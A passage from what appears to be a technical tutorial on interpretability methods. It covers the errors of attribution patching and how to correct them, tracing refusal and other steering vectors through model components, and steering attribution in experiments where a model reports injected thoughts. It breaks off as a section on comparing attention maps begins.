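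Curvature causes errors. If *M*(*a*) = *a*² and the patch moves *a* from 1 to 2, the score really rises by 3. The gradient at 1 is 2, so attribution patching predicts a rise of 2. The next term in the expansion, half the second derivative times *δ*², adds 1 and makes the estimate exact. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use the size of this omitted term relative to the estimate as a reliability score:

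$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla_a M\cdot\delta|}$$

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the component's activation. In the example the reliability score is 1/2 = 0.5. Despite its name, a higher value means a less reliable estimate.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

The linear estimate is least accurate when a patch changes a query or key. If only one key changes, the attention weight on that token is a sigmoid function of how well the key matches the query, relative to the other tokens' keys. Suppose the patch lowers this relative match from 8 to −2. The attention weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. But the sigmoid is almost flat at 8, so the gradient there gives an estimated drop of only 0.003. Anyone relying on the estimate would conclude that the patch has almost no effect, when it removes most of the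 head's attention to the token.

The second-order term raises the predicted drop only to 0.02, because the curvature at 8 is as small as the slope. The reliability score of about 5 indicates that the estimate is unreliable, but a correction computed at 8 contains almost no information about the steep part of the curve near 0. Tanyel and Ayvaz give a rule of thumb for how far away the steep part is: a small attention weight α becomes large only once its match has changed by about log(1/α). Here the other tokens share a weight of 0.0003, so the match has to fall by about 8 before they gain much weight.

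A second-order correction can also be much too large. If the same move of −10 starts at 2, the true drop is again 0.88, but the gradient estimate is 1.05 and the second-order estimate is 5.05. Splitting the move into five equal steps and recomputing the slope and curvature at each step gives estimates of 0.95 from the first starting point and 0.92 from the second.

AtP\*, the method of Kramár and colleagues, avoids the problem for queries and keys by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for what follows. For a patched query at position *i*, the estimate is

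$$\sum_j \Delta A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

where $\Delta A_{ij}$ is the true change in each weight. If one unit of attention to the token is worth 3 points of score, this gives −0.88 × 3 = −2.64 for that token, while ordinary attribution patching gives −0.01. A patched key can change the attention of every later position, so its estimate also sums over those positions. Recomputing the weights for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

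Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia-12B with a prompt about Barcelona and Spain and a counterpart about Beijing and China. The ordinary version missed many important components, most visibly keys and queries whose patches greatly changed the attention weights. Recomputing the weights removed most of these misses.

The other part of AtP\* deals with direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel. For example, a neuron in a 26-layer model might add 5 to the score directly and subtract 4.5 through one later layer, for a total effect of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true effect. AtP\* blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, repeats the estimate for each blocked layer, and averages the absolute values. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives 5, which raises the neuron's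 average to about 0.25.

This takes roughly one extra backward pass per layer, and it is less useful across many prompts because whether two effects cancel tends to depend on the prompt. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full method for a single pair of prompts. For many pairs, they recommend only recomputing the weights for attention components, and using ordinary attribution patching for neurons.

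### Scoring connections

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same estimate to connections between components, as a fast substitute for path patching. Because the residual stream is a sum, the output of a sender *u* enters the input of every later receiver *v* as a separate term. Edge attribution patching multiplies the change in that term by the gradient at the receiver's input:

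$$\text{effect of } u\to v\;\approx\;(u_{\text{corrupted}}-u_{\text{clean}})\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial(\text{input of }v)}$$

In the toy model, corrupting the flag that layer 2 reads changes the flag by −1, and the gradient is 2. Their product, −2, is the connection's score, and it matches layer 1's indirect effect. One backward pass is enough to score all connections. Zhang and Wang scored the 32,491 connections of GPT-2 Small on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds.

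Syed and colleagues kept the connections with the largest absolute scores as the circuit. On two of three tasks, this method was better than a much slower algorithm based on exact patching at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand. But the individual scores were poor estimates. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the fit between estimated and exact scores had an R² of only 0.27 and a slope of 0.531. Syed and colleagues took the slope to mean that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. Noise alone could also produce a slope this low. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and an R² of 0.27, the slope is √0.27, or about 0.52.

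They had better evidence for a few connections with unusually high estimates. When they gradually changed one of these from its clean to its corrupted value, the logit difference rose and then levelled off, so a linear estimate from the starting point was too high. Their results are from 2023 and a very small model, so the newer measurements below are a better guide to the size of the errors.

Edge attribution patching also fails completely with one popular score, the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions have moved from the original ones. Before any patch, this distance is zero, its minimum, so every gradient is also zero. The logit difference does not have this problem.

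Hanna and colleagues combined the method with integrated gradients in 2024. Their version moves the input in *T* steps from the corrupted prompt's embeddings $x^*$ to the clean prompt's embeddings $x$, and averages the gradients at the receiver along the way. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses a variant that takes the gradient at the middle of each step:

$$(u-u^*)\cdot\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial(\text{input of }v)}\right|_{x^*+\frac{i-0.5}{T}(x-x^*)}$$

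Here $u$ and $u^*$ are the sender's outputs on the two prompts. The original implementation took the gradient at the end of each step. Taking it at the midpoint requires no extra computation, and the error shrinks with the square of the number of steps instead of in proportion to it. For *a*², with *a* moved from 1 to 2, five end points give 3.2 and a single midpoint gives the exact answer of 3. For the sigmoid, with its input moved from 8 to −2, one midpoint gives 0.45 and five give 0.89, close to the true 0.88.

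Tanyel and Ayvaz also found midpoint gradients more accurate for estimating the effect of copying the whole final state before the output. If the data contain every pair of prompts in both directions, their theory predicts that the error from starting-point gradients will be about twice the midpoint error, with the opposite sign.

Averaging gradients along the input path helps with saturation, but it does not estimate the effect of patching one component, because all components move together. If the score is the product of two heads' outputs, each going from 0 to 1, the averaged gradient gives each head 0.5. But restoring one head in the corrupted run changes the score by 0, and corrupting one in the clean run changes it by −1. Moving each head along its own path while holding the others fixed would recover the exact effect with enough steps. However, ten steps for each of the 1,024 heads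 in Llama-3.1-8B would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, while patching every head exactly takes 1,024 forward passes.

### Relevance in place of gradients

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and Khakzar (2025), in *RelP*, replaced the gradients in attribution patching with the coefficients that layer-wise relevance propagation uses to pass relevance back through the layers. Their method, relevance patching, takes the same amount of computation as attribution patching. They report the clearest improvements for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The most striking result is for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large on the "John and Mary" task, where the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching.

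This is probably because relevance propagation replaces the slope of a nonlinear function with the ratio of its output to its input. For a saturated score, such as the smaller of *y* and 1 when *y* is 2, the slope is 0 but the ratio is 1/2, so relevance patching correctly predicts a change of −1 when a patch moves *y* to 0. The ratio isn't always more accurate, though. If a patch moves *y* only to 1, the score stays the same, but relevance patching predicts a change of −0.5. A high correlation in one task therefore doesn't guarantee a high correlation in another, and it doesn't show that the estimates are the right size.

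### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang measured the errors of attribution patching in models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters and tried to correct them with the second-order term. Computing all of *H* would take far too much computation, but the correction needs only the product *Hδ*, which can be found by computing the gradient, multiplying it by *δ*, and differentiating the result. On Pythia-410M, this raised the time for all components from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds per prompt.

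The error is the mean absolute error of the estimates for the five attention heads with the largest exact effects, divided by the range of exact effects. In the table, "names" means prompts like "John and Mary", and "facts" means factual completions in which a random token replaced one word.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
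| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

A single correction helped in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task. The exception was Pythia-410M on names, where the patches were so large that the correction overshot, as in the sigmoid example that starts at 2. For facts, the errors remained large even with five steps.

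Curvature is probably not the only cause of those remaining errors. If it were, integrated gradients along each head's own path should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. But on Pythia-410M's names, going from 10 to 35 steps increased the error from 17.3% to 18.5%. On Gemma-2-2B's facts, ten steps left an error of 40.6%, almost the same as the five-step correction.

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the layers after the patched component, and little from the component's own nonlinear function. They compared the curvature of the whole remaining network with the curvature of a neuron's activation function. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors of more than 750%.

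This conclusion is sound for attention heads and the residual stream, since their outputs pass through no further nonlinearity before they reach later layers, but it is doubtful for neurons. In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 35% when they patched neurons before the activation function and 4% when they patched them after it. The exact effect is the same in both cases, and only the activation function separates the two estimates, so it must account for most of the error. The local correction they tested also seems to omit a factor for how strongly the score depends on each neuron's output. The effect of a neuron's curvature on the score is proportional to this dependence.

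In any case, it is better to patch neurons after the activation function. Kramár and colleagues do this because it makes the relation between activation and score closer to linear. Error also depends on the size of the component. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 4% for heads but 45% for the residual stream. Attribution patching is therefore least suited to whole layers, where it also saves the least computation. An exact map of the residual stream for the five-token Big Ben prompt in Gemma-2-2B takes only 130 runs.

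Zhang and Wang's disagreement with AtP\*, which corrects for a local nonlinearity, is smaller than it looks. They report that AtP\* reduced the error for heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.9%, while their own correction reduced it to 1.0%. But they tested the outputs of heads, while AtP\* recomputes attention weights to improve estimates for queries and keys, which feed directly into the softmax.

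### Which estimates to distrust

The reliability score is moderately good at detecting inaccurate estimates. Across 3,600 estimates in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of those that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged ones had errors that large. The score worked much better when Zhang and Wang left out the quarter of components with the smallest patches. Many false positives are tolerable if checking a component takes little compute.

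Attribution patching can miss an important component, such as head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small. This head is one of those that detect the repeated name in "John and Mary" prompts, and its exact effect, 0.765, is the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so someone who studied only the top 20 heads by this estimate would have overlooked it. The second-order correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, but the estimate was still far below the true effect. However, the head's reliability score of 1.32 would have flagged it, and one exact patching run would have measured its true effect.

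A second-order correction for a single head takes one forward and two backward passes, while patching the head exactly takes one forward pass, so the correction can save time only when one calculation serves many components. Zhang and Wang describe a calculation that does this by shifting all components together and then separating out each one's part of the result. As they describe it, each part would also include half of that component's interactions with all the others. For the product of two heads' outputs, the ordinary gradient correctly gives −1 as the effect of corrupting one head, but this correction would change the estimate to −0.5.

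### Learning the error from a few exact measurements

A follow-up by two of the same researchers and a third compares the costs directly. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, observed that many components on the same prompt have errors in the same direction. Their method, Guided-AP, spends a budget of 256 exact measurements on the neurons of one layer:

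1. It measures 64 neurons, drawn evenly from those with small, medium and large estimates, and takes the median of their errors.
2. It uses the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.
3. It adds the median error to the estimates of all neurons that it has not measured.

For instance, if the exact effects in the sample are typically 0.02 higher than the estimates, an unmeasured neuron with an estimate of 0.10 gets a corrected estimate of 0.12. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the error increased in eight of nine settings.

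They tested the method on Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. The errors below are totals over all neurons in a layer, divided by the total size of the exact effects, so they are not comparable with those in the previous table.

| Method | Names: error | Names: seconds per layer | Facts: error | Facts: seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 | 1.83% | 0.3 |
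| Measuring the largest estimates exactly | 1.29% | 2.6 | 1.73% | 1.3 |
| One-step second-order correction | 1.32% | 18.7 | 1.76% | 18.7 |
| Five-step second-order correction | 1.31% | 169 | 1.76% | 169 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 | 1.23% | 1.3 |
| Measuring every neuron exactly | 0% | 125 | 0% | 53 |

The second-order corrections were slower than measuring the effects with the largest estimates, and no more accurate. With five steps, they took longer than measuring the whole layer. In the main experiment, with 100 prompts per task, Guided-AP had lower error than exact measurements that took the same time, by 17% on names, 26% on facts and 20% on subject–verb agreement. On two larger Qwen3 models, the reductions ranged from 11% to 24%.

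The error was already below 2% before these reductions, and both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. Someone who only wants to know which neurons to intervene on would therefore gain little from Guided-AP. It is more useful when the sizes of many small effects matter.

In the second form of the method, Zhang and colleagues used errors measured on some prompts to correct estimates on others. They made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 prompts, calculated each measured head's average error, and used it to correct that head's average estimate on 100 new prompts. For facts, the correction reduced the error of the averages by 75% on Qwen3-8B and 79% on Qwen2.5-7B, although the measurements covered only 13% and 18% of the heads, respectively. For names, it increased the error on Qwen2.5-7B by 52%, and for subject–verb agreement it was unclear whether the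 correction helped.

The failure on names is consistent with selection bias. Guided-AP measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimate was large, and the errors there may differ from those on a typical prompt. A correction reduces the error only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size. If the estimates are on average 0.1 too low, adding 0.15 helps, but adding 0.25 makes them worse. In the settings where the correction works, the researchers project that it recovers the time spent on the initial measurements after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts. For an analysis of 100 prompts, exact measurement was always the better use of the time.

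### A working procedure

Zhang and Wang suggest screening all components with attribution patching, flagging the doubtful estimates, and applying their second-order correction to those. Given the later timings, measuring the flagged components exactly makes more sense, as Kramár and colleagues do for the components with the largest estimates.

1. **Decide whether to estimate at all.** For whole layers and short prompts, exact patching is affordable and much more accurate. Estimates are worthwhile for heads, neurons and connections.
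2. **Screen.** Run both prompts, compute the gradient of the logit difference, and estimate every effect. Take neurons after their activation function, and recompute the attention weights for queries and keys. With several pairs of prompts, average the absolute values, so that positive and negative effects do not cancel.
3. **Flag.** Besides the largest estimates, mark components with a high reliability score if it is available. Components with a large direct effect but a small estimated total effect also deserve a check, because their direct and indirect effects may have cancelled.
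4. **Measure the flagged components exactly.** Start with the largest estimates and continue until the effects are too small to matter for the planned intervention. This exposes every component that the screening overrated.
5. **Look for missed components.** Patch random groups of the remaining components and compare the groups that contain a given component with those that don't. If effects roughly add up, the difference estimates that component's effect. Kramár and colleagues use a statistical test on these differences to put an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the largest effect that the screening could have missed.

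## Following a steering vector from its layer to the output

The patching experiments so far compared two prompts that differ in one respect. To trace a steering vector, researchers run the same prompt twice, once with the vector and once without. If they add a vector *s* with strength α at layer ℓ, the two runs are identical before that point, and there they differ by exactly α*s*:

$$h^{\ell}_{\text{steered}}=h^{\ell}_{\text{unsteered}}+\alpha s$$

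The steered and unsteered runs use the same prompt, so the vector causes any later difference between them. Their positions also match, so there is no need to find a second prompt of the same length. The formulas for recovery and faithfulness stay the same, with the steered run as the clean run and the unsteered run as the corrupted one.

This comparison shows how the vector produces a behaviour, but the model may produce the same behaviour differently without the vector. For example, if a vector makes a model refuse to give a bread recipe, the components that turn the vector into a refusal may differ from those the model uses to refuse a dangerous request without steering.

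### How the vector changes on its way up

The most direct way to follow a vector is to subtract the unsteered residual stream from the steered one at every later layer. In practice, later layers change the direction of this difference. It would stay at α*s* all the way to the output if the vector didn't affect what those layers add to the stream.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a separate steering vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to make the models better at mathematics. In the Qwen model, one layer after a vector was added, the changes it caused in individual tokens' hidden states still pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity to their average of at least 0.8. The similarity then declined, though never below 0.3, and rose again near the output. At each later layer,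 the change was almost at right angles to the vector trained for that layer, so an early vector doesn't work by turning into a later one.

No later layer processes a vector added at the last layer, so there is nothing left to trace. In the Qwen model, the last-layer vector mostly made the response more likely to begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt without steering gave about 75% of the vector's gain in accuracy.

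Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B to report steering, then followed the difference between its steered and unsteered activations through the layers. They added vectors for 18 new concepts at layer 28 and compared the difference at each layer with the average final difference for the training concepts. The cosine similarity rose steadily from about 0.2 at layer 28 to about 0.75 at layer 41. They also fitted a formula (one matrix and one constant vector) that predicts the final difference from the original vector. When they added the predicted difference at layer 41, the model reported steering with a probability of 0.503, compared with 0.502 for ordinary steering. Adding the original vector at layer 41 gave 0.326, so the reports depended on how the layers in between transformed the vector.

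*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) cautions that this kind of fine-tuning may add a mechanism specific to the task. Here, part of the mechanism existed before fine-tuning. A similar formula predicted the final difference almost as well in the original model, but the direction it predicted did not make the fine-tuned model report steering.

### Patching a whole response

Subtracting residual streams shows how the vector changes, but not which components change it. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) looked for these components in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, using vectors that make a model refuse more or fewer requests.

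Ordinary patching scores a single next token, but a refusal is a whole response. Once the steered and unsteered models generate different words, they are continuing different texts. Cheng and colleagues therefore hold the text fixed. They generate a response with the steered model, feed it to both runs, and compare the predictions at each position. For example, when asked for a bread recipe, the steered model might write "I cannot help", while the unsteered model would have begun with "Sure". The score at the first position is the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Sure". At the second position, both runs have been given "I". If the steered run now predicts "cannot" and the unsteered run predicts "love", the score is the logit of "cannot" minus the logit of "love". They skip positions where both runs predict the same token and average the scores over the rest. They also repeat the procedure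 with the unsteered response as the fixed text.

The average may be less informative about the decision to refuse than it seems. For Gemma, 99 steered responses to harmless prompts gave 9,724 positions, or about 98 per response. Since a refusal usually shows in the first few words, many of these positions probably reflect how the model words the rest of its answer.

To score the connections between components, Cheng and colleagues used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Where the usual version moves from one prompt's embeddings to another's, they raised the steering strength from zero to its full value in *T* = 10 steps:

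$$\text{effect of }u\to v\;\approx\;(u_{\text{steered}}-u_{\text{unsteered}})\cdot\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial(\text{input of }v)}\right|_{\text{strength }\frac{i-0.5}{T}\alpha}$$

Every step is a run that weaker steering would produce, whereas a point halfway between the embeddings of two prompts usually doesn't correspond to any text.

They then built circuits from the highest-scoring connections, held all other connections at their unsteered values, and enlarged each circuit until it recovered 85% of the steering effect. Connections below the steering layer don't count, because the steered and unsteered runs are identical there.

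| Model | Connections from the steering layer up | Connections in the circuit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
| Qwen3 8B | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

Random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10% in Gemma and did similarly badly in Llama. When the researchers steered only the connections outside the circuit, almost none of the effect remained. Gemma's circuit contains about 71 of the 188 connections that leave the steering layer directly, so the vector still reached the rest of the model through the other 117, and cutting it off at its source does not fully explain the loss. These results are good evidence that the effect takes particular routes, but 16,100 connections are far too many for a person to examine one by one.

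Cheng and colleagues compared three kinds of steering vector in Gemma and Llama. The first was the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They trained the second to make example responses more likely, and the third to favour one of two responses, only one of which was a refusal. The vectors were not very similar, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42. But about 90% or more of the connections in a smaller circuit for one vector were also in a larger circuit for another. Each vector's circuit also recovered most of the effect of the other two vectors.

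This suggests that a refusal vector's route depends more on the layer where it is added than on the method used to find it. However, the vectors were not fully independent, because the researchers used the mean-difference vector to generate some of the training responses for the other two.

### What a head copies from steered tokens

A head can respond to a steering vector by attending to different tokens or by copying something different from them. The second effect has a simple formula. These models normalise the residual stream before each attention block by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries and multiplying each entry by a learned factor γ. After steering, the head's input from token *j* is

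$$\frac{(x_j+\alpha s)\odot\gamma}{r_j},\qquad r_j=\mathrm{RMS}(x_j+\alpha s)$$

Multiplying by the attention weights and by $W_{OV}$, and then summing over the tokens, gives

$$\mathrm{head}_i=\sum_j \frac{A_{ij}}{r_j}\,(x_j\odot\gamma)W_{OV}\;+\;\alpha\left(\sum_j\frac{A_{ij}}{r_j}\right)(s\odot\gamma)W_{OV}$$

Cheng and colleagues call the last factor, $(s\odot\gamma)W_{OV}$, the head's steering value vector. It depends on the head and the steering vector but not on the prompt, which affects only the number multiplying it.

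Every token carries the same added vector and the attention weights sum to one, so this number doesn't change much when the head attends elsewhere. For three tokens with $r_j$ of 50, 50 and 40, attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 multiply the steering value vector by 0.0205α. Weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 make a very different attention map, but they multiply the vector by 0.024α, only 17% more.

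That holds only if one steers every token, as Cheng and colleagues did. If one steers a single token *j*, the sum reduces to $A_{ij}/r_j$, and a head that doesn't attend to that token receives none of the vector directly. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered only the first turn of a conversation and asked the model about it in the second, so the vector could affect the answer only through attention to the earlier tokens.

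Steering value vectors can be easier to interpret than the steering vector itself. For Gemma's vector trained on example responses, the logit lens gave unrelated word fragments, but for the steering value vector of one head in layer 16, its top tokens included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "prohibit". The results for other heads are less clear. The researchers selected the tokens in their figures from the top 20, and the full list for one head in layer 17 includes "never" and "malignant" among many unrelated words. Another head in layer 17 had a strongly negative score, and words about harm appeared only after the researchers reversed the sign of its steering value vector. They interpret this as a sign that the steering vector partly works against itself.

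### Freezing the attention weights

Steering can also change the attention weights. Leaving aside normalisation and the encoding of token positions, the match between positions *i* and *j* becomes

$$(x_i+\alpha s)W_{QK}(x_j+\alpha s)^{\top}=x_iW_{QK}x_j^{\top}+\alpha\, sW_{QK}x_j^{\top}+\left(\alpha\, x_iW_{QK}s^{\top}+\alpha^2 sW_{QK}s^{\top}\right)$$

The terms in brackets are the same for every token *j*, so they cancel in the softmax. The remaining middle term can shift attention from some tokens to others. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) examines a form of steering that changes only the queries, where a single term of this kind describes the whole change in attention scores. Residual-stream steering changes queries, keys, values and MLP outputs at once, so measuring the contribution of attention weights requires an experiment.

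Cheng and colleagues froze the attention weights while steering with the mean-difference vector. Before generating each token, they ran the model without steering and saved the attention weights of every layer. They then ran it with steering, using the saved attention weights, added the most likely token to the response, and repeated this for the next token. In a second test, they froze the value vectors in the same way. Two further tests removed only the steering vector's direct effects, by subtracting it from the inputs to the heads' value matrices or to the MLP blocks. They measured success by the share of responses that changed as intended, for three models on harmless and harmful prompts.

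| Effect of steering that the test removes | Average loss, percentage points | Range over six tests |
|---|---|---|
| All changes in attention weights | 8.83 | 3 to 15 |
| All changes in values | 64.00 | 47 to 96 |
| Direct effect on values | 47.00 | 17 to 86 |
| Direct effect on MLP inputs | 45.17 | 23 to 76 |

Steering changed the outcome by about 89 percentage points on average, so the attention weights account for roughly a tenth of its effect. The losses overlap, so they can't be added together. Freezing the values also removes steering's direct effect on them, which accounts for nearly three quarters of that loss. No test froze all changes in the MLP blocks, so the table doesn't show that values matter more than MLP blocks. For the mean-difference vector, about half of the highest-scoring connections lead into MLP blocks, between 16% and 32% into values, and at most 8% into queries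 or keys.

Low scores for queries and keys would be weak evidence by themselves, since gradients can badly underestimate effects that pass through the softmax. The freezing test provides independent support because it doesn't use gradients. It removes the changes in attention that the vector causes within each run, but not those that follow from the new text, because the unsteered run's input includes everything the steered model has written so far. For example, once the response begins with "I cannot", the saved attention weights are those of a model continuing a refusal.

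Sinii and colleagues had found something similar for reasoning. They added a vector just before the last layer, so it passed through only one attention block and one MLP block. In the Qwen model, adding it to the queries or keys of any single head had little effect on accuracy, but adding it to the values of one head produced the full gain. A vector trained for the point just after the attention block worked equally well. In the Llama model, about 70% of the gain remained when the vector bypassed attention, and no single head accounted for the rest.

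Cheng and colleagues tested only refusal and one steering layer per model, the layer where the mean-difference vector worked best. Attention weights might matter more for a behaviour that depends on finding a particular word in the prompt, or for a vector followed by more attention layers.

### Attributing an effect to steering strength

A refusal vector is obviously connected to the behaviour it changes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces a less obvious effect, in which adding a vector for "bread" makes a model say it has noticed an injected thought. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced this experiment in 2025 in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. *Can LLMs Introspect?* examines whether such reports reflect more than a sensitivity to irregularities, but tracing the effect doesn't require settling that question.

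The newer study mainly used Gemma3-27B, which has 62 layers. For each of 500 concepts, the researchers subtracted the average activation for ordinary nouns from the activation for a prompt such as "Tell me about bread". They added the resulting vector at layer 37 and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model said yes in 38% of these trials on average, and never in trials without a vector. The detection rate was at least 90% for 55 concepts and zero for 63 others. The researchers focus on whether the model answers "Yes" or "No", because naming the concept is less surprising when its vector directly promotes the word.

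To find the components responsible, they developed a method called steering attribution. It works with features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to express activations as a sum of a few active features, and from transcoders, which do the same for the computation of an MLP block. A feature can contribute to the effect only if it responds to the vector and the output responds to it. Steering attribution therefore multiplies two gradients. If $z_k$ is the activation of feature *k* and *M* is the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit, the chain rule gives

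$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial\alpha}=\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{cut}}\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_k}\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial\alpha}$$

The sum has to run over a complete cut, which is a set of variables that every path from the vector to the output passes through and that don't influence one another. The residual stream of a single layer, at all token positions, is a complete cut. If features represent the stream, the sum must also include a term for the part they fail to reconstruct.

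The toy model from earlier sections shows why both conditions are necessary. Suppose the steering strength sets the flag *a*. After layer 1, the residual stream contains the direct contribution 0.3*a* and the flag itself, and their terms add up to the total effect of 2.3 per unit of strength. Layer 2's output alone misses the direct 0.3, so it isn't a complete cut. The outputs of both layers together aren't one either, because layer 1 influences layer 2 and adding their terms would count part of the effect twice.

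The gradients can change a great deal as steering becomes stronger, so the researchers integrate them from zero to full strength, as in integrated gradients:

$$\text{importance}_k=\frac{1}{M(\alpha)-M(0)}\int_0^{\alpha}\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_k}\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial\alpha'}\,d\alpha'$$

Over a complete cut, these values add up to one. For example, a feature might promote "No" and have an activation that falls from 1 to 0 as the steering strength rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 0. If *M* is −2 times this activation, steering at strength 2 raises *M* from −2 to 0. At strength 2 the feature is inactive, so the gradient and the attribution based on it are both zero. The gradient at strength 0 predicts a rise of 4, twice the true value. The integral gives the correct rise of 2, so the feature receives an importance of one. Each step of the integral takes about as much computation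 as four forward passes, regardless of the number of features.

For each concept, the researchers summed the importance of all features in each MLP block and each attention block, then drew one heat map for each type of block. The MLP block in layer 45 had a strong positive value for many concepts, and the one in layer 38, directly after the injection, had one for several. Among attention blocks, layers 39 and 61 stood out. These values are not shares of a total, because the blocks feed into one another and part of the signal can bypass any one of them.

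Ablation confirmed the importance of layer 45. When the researchers replaced its MLP output in steered runs with the average from unsteered runs, detection fell from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any block. It was also the only block whose steered output significantly raised detection when copied into an unsteered run. Detection still stayed above half its original rate without it, so the signal must also reach the output by other routes.

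The researchers traced much of the effect to what they call gate features, which promote "No" by default and become less active under a strong injected vector. They took the 200 features that pushed most strongly towards "No" and returned them to their unsteered activations during steered runs, which lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their steered activations into unsteered runs raised detection to at most 25.1%. The most important gate is in layer 45, which fits the heat map. Earlier features, mostly in the layers just after the injection, respond to the vector and suppress the gates. Each has only a weak effect, so the researchers had to return about 441,000 of them to their unsteered values to lower detection from 38.6% to 13.8%.

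A layer map made for one steering vector may be wrong once someone adds another. The researchers trained a second vector to make the model report injections more reliably, and added it at layer 29 in every run. It raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points. With this vector in place, the main gate became less important and attribution shifted to layers 58 to 61.

### Where attribution and ablation disagree

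The attention blocks in layers 39 and 61 scored highly, yet replacing the output of any single attention block with its unsteered average hardly changed detection. For the 50 heads with the largest gradient scores, the researchers trained probes on the residual stream just before and just after each head to separate concepts the model usually detects from those it usually misses. On average, accuracy changed by −0.1 percentage points, so no head seemed to add much information about whether detection would succeed.

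The researchers suggest that the model either has redundant circuits or relies mostly on its MLP blocks. If the attention blocks are redundant, self-repair could hide the loss of any one of them. Testing this would require ablating several blocks together, which the study doesn't report, so redundancy remains unproven.

The mismatch could also arise without redundancy, because the two methods measure different things. Attribution explains a logit difference, while ablation measures how often the model reports an injection. If the probability of "Yes" is already close to 1, a small drop in the logit difference hardly changes how often the model gives that answer. The choice of concepts may also contribute, since layer 39 scored highly for several concepts, whereas the ablation result is an average over 500. The study tests neither possibility. Comparing the logit difference before and after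 ablation for each concept would test both.

The researchers also tested the 200 features with the strongest direct push towards "Yes", chosen using the same kind of score that had identified the gates. Returning these features to their unsteered activations did not noticeably reduce detection, and copying their steered activations into unsteered runs produced almost no detections. Direct logit attribution had picked out both groups, but causal tests were needed to show that only the gates mattered for detection.

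A general push towards agreement from some concept vectors may contribute to the role of the "Yes" features, but it can't fully explain it. The researchers tested this by taking pairs of concepts that the model usually detects and steering with the difference between their vectors, first in one direction and then in the opposite one. If a single direction promoted "Yes", at most one of the two should trigger detection, but both did in 23.3% of the pairs.

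Why the "Yes" features have no effect is less clear, and the study doesn't test the possible reasons separately:

- **Constant activity.** A feature that is just as active without steering can have a high direct attribution, although resetting it changes nothing. This can't explain every case, because the researchers report that steering does activate some of these features, including several associated with exclamations and informal transitions.
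- **Cancellation.** Later layers may undo the push towards "Yes". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that signs of detection weaken in the final layers of three open models, which makes this plausible but doesn't show that it happens to these particular features.
- **Active gates.** In an unsteered run, the gates still promote "No", and the "Yes" features may be too weak to overcome them. This would explain why copying their activations fails, but not why resetting them in a steered run has no effect.

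Steering attribution would identify the features with constant activity, since their sensitivity to steering is zero. One could test the gates' influence by copying the steered activations of the gates and the "Yes" features into an unsteered run and checking whether the "Yes" features add to the 25.1% the gates achieve alone.

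## Comparing attention maps before and after an intervention

Researchers compare attention maps of the same text from runs with and without the intervention, because a column that is dark after the intervention may have been just as dark before it.

### Subtracting one map from another

The comparison takes four steps:

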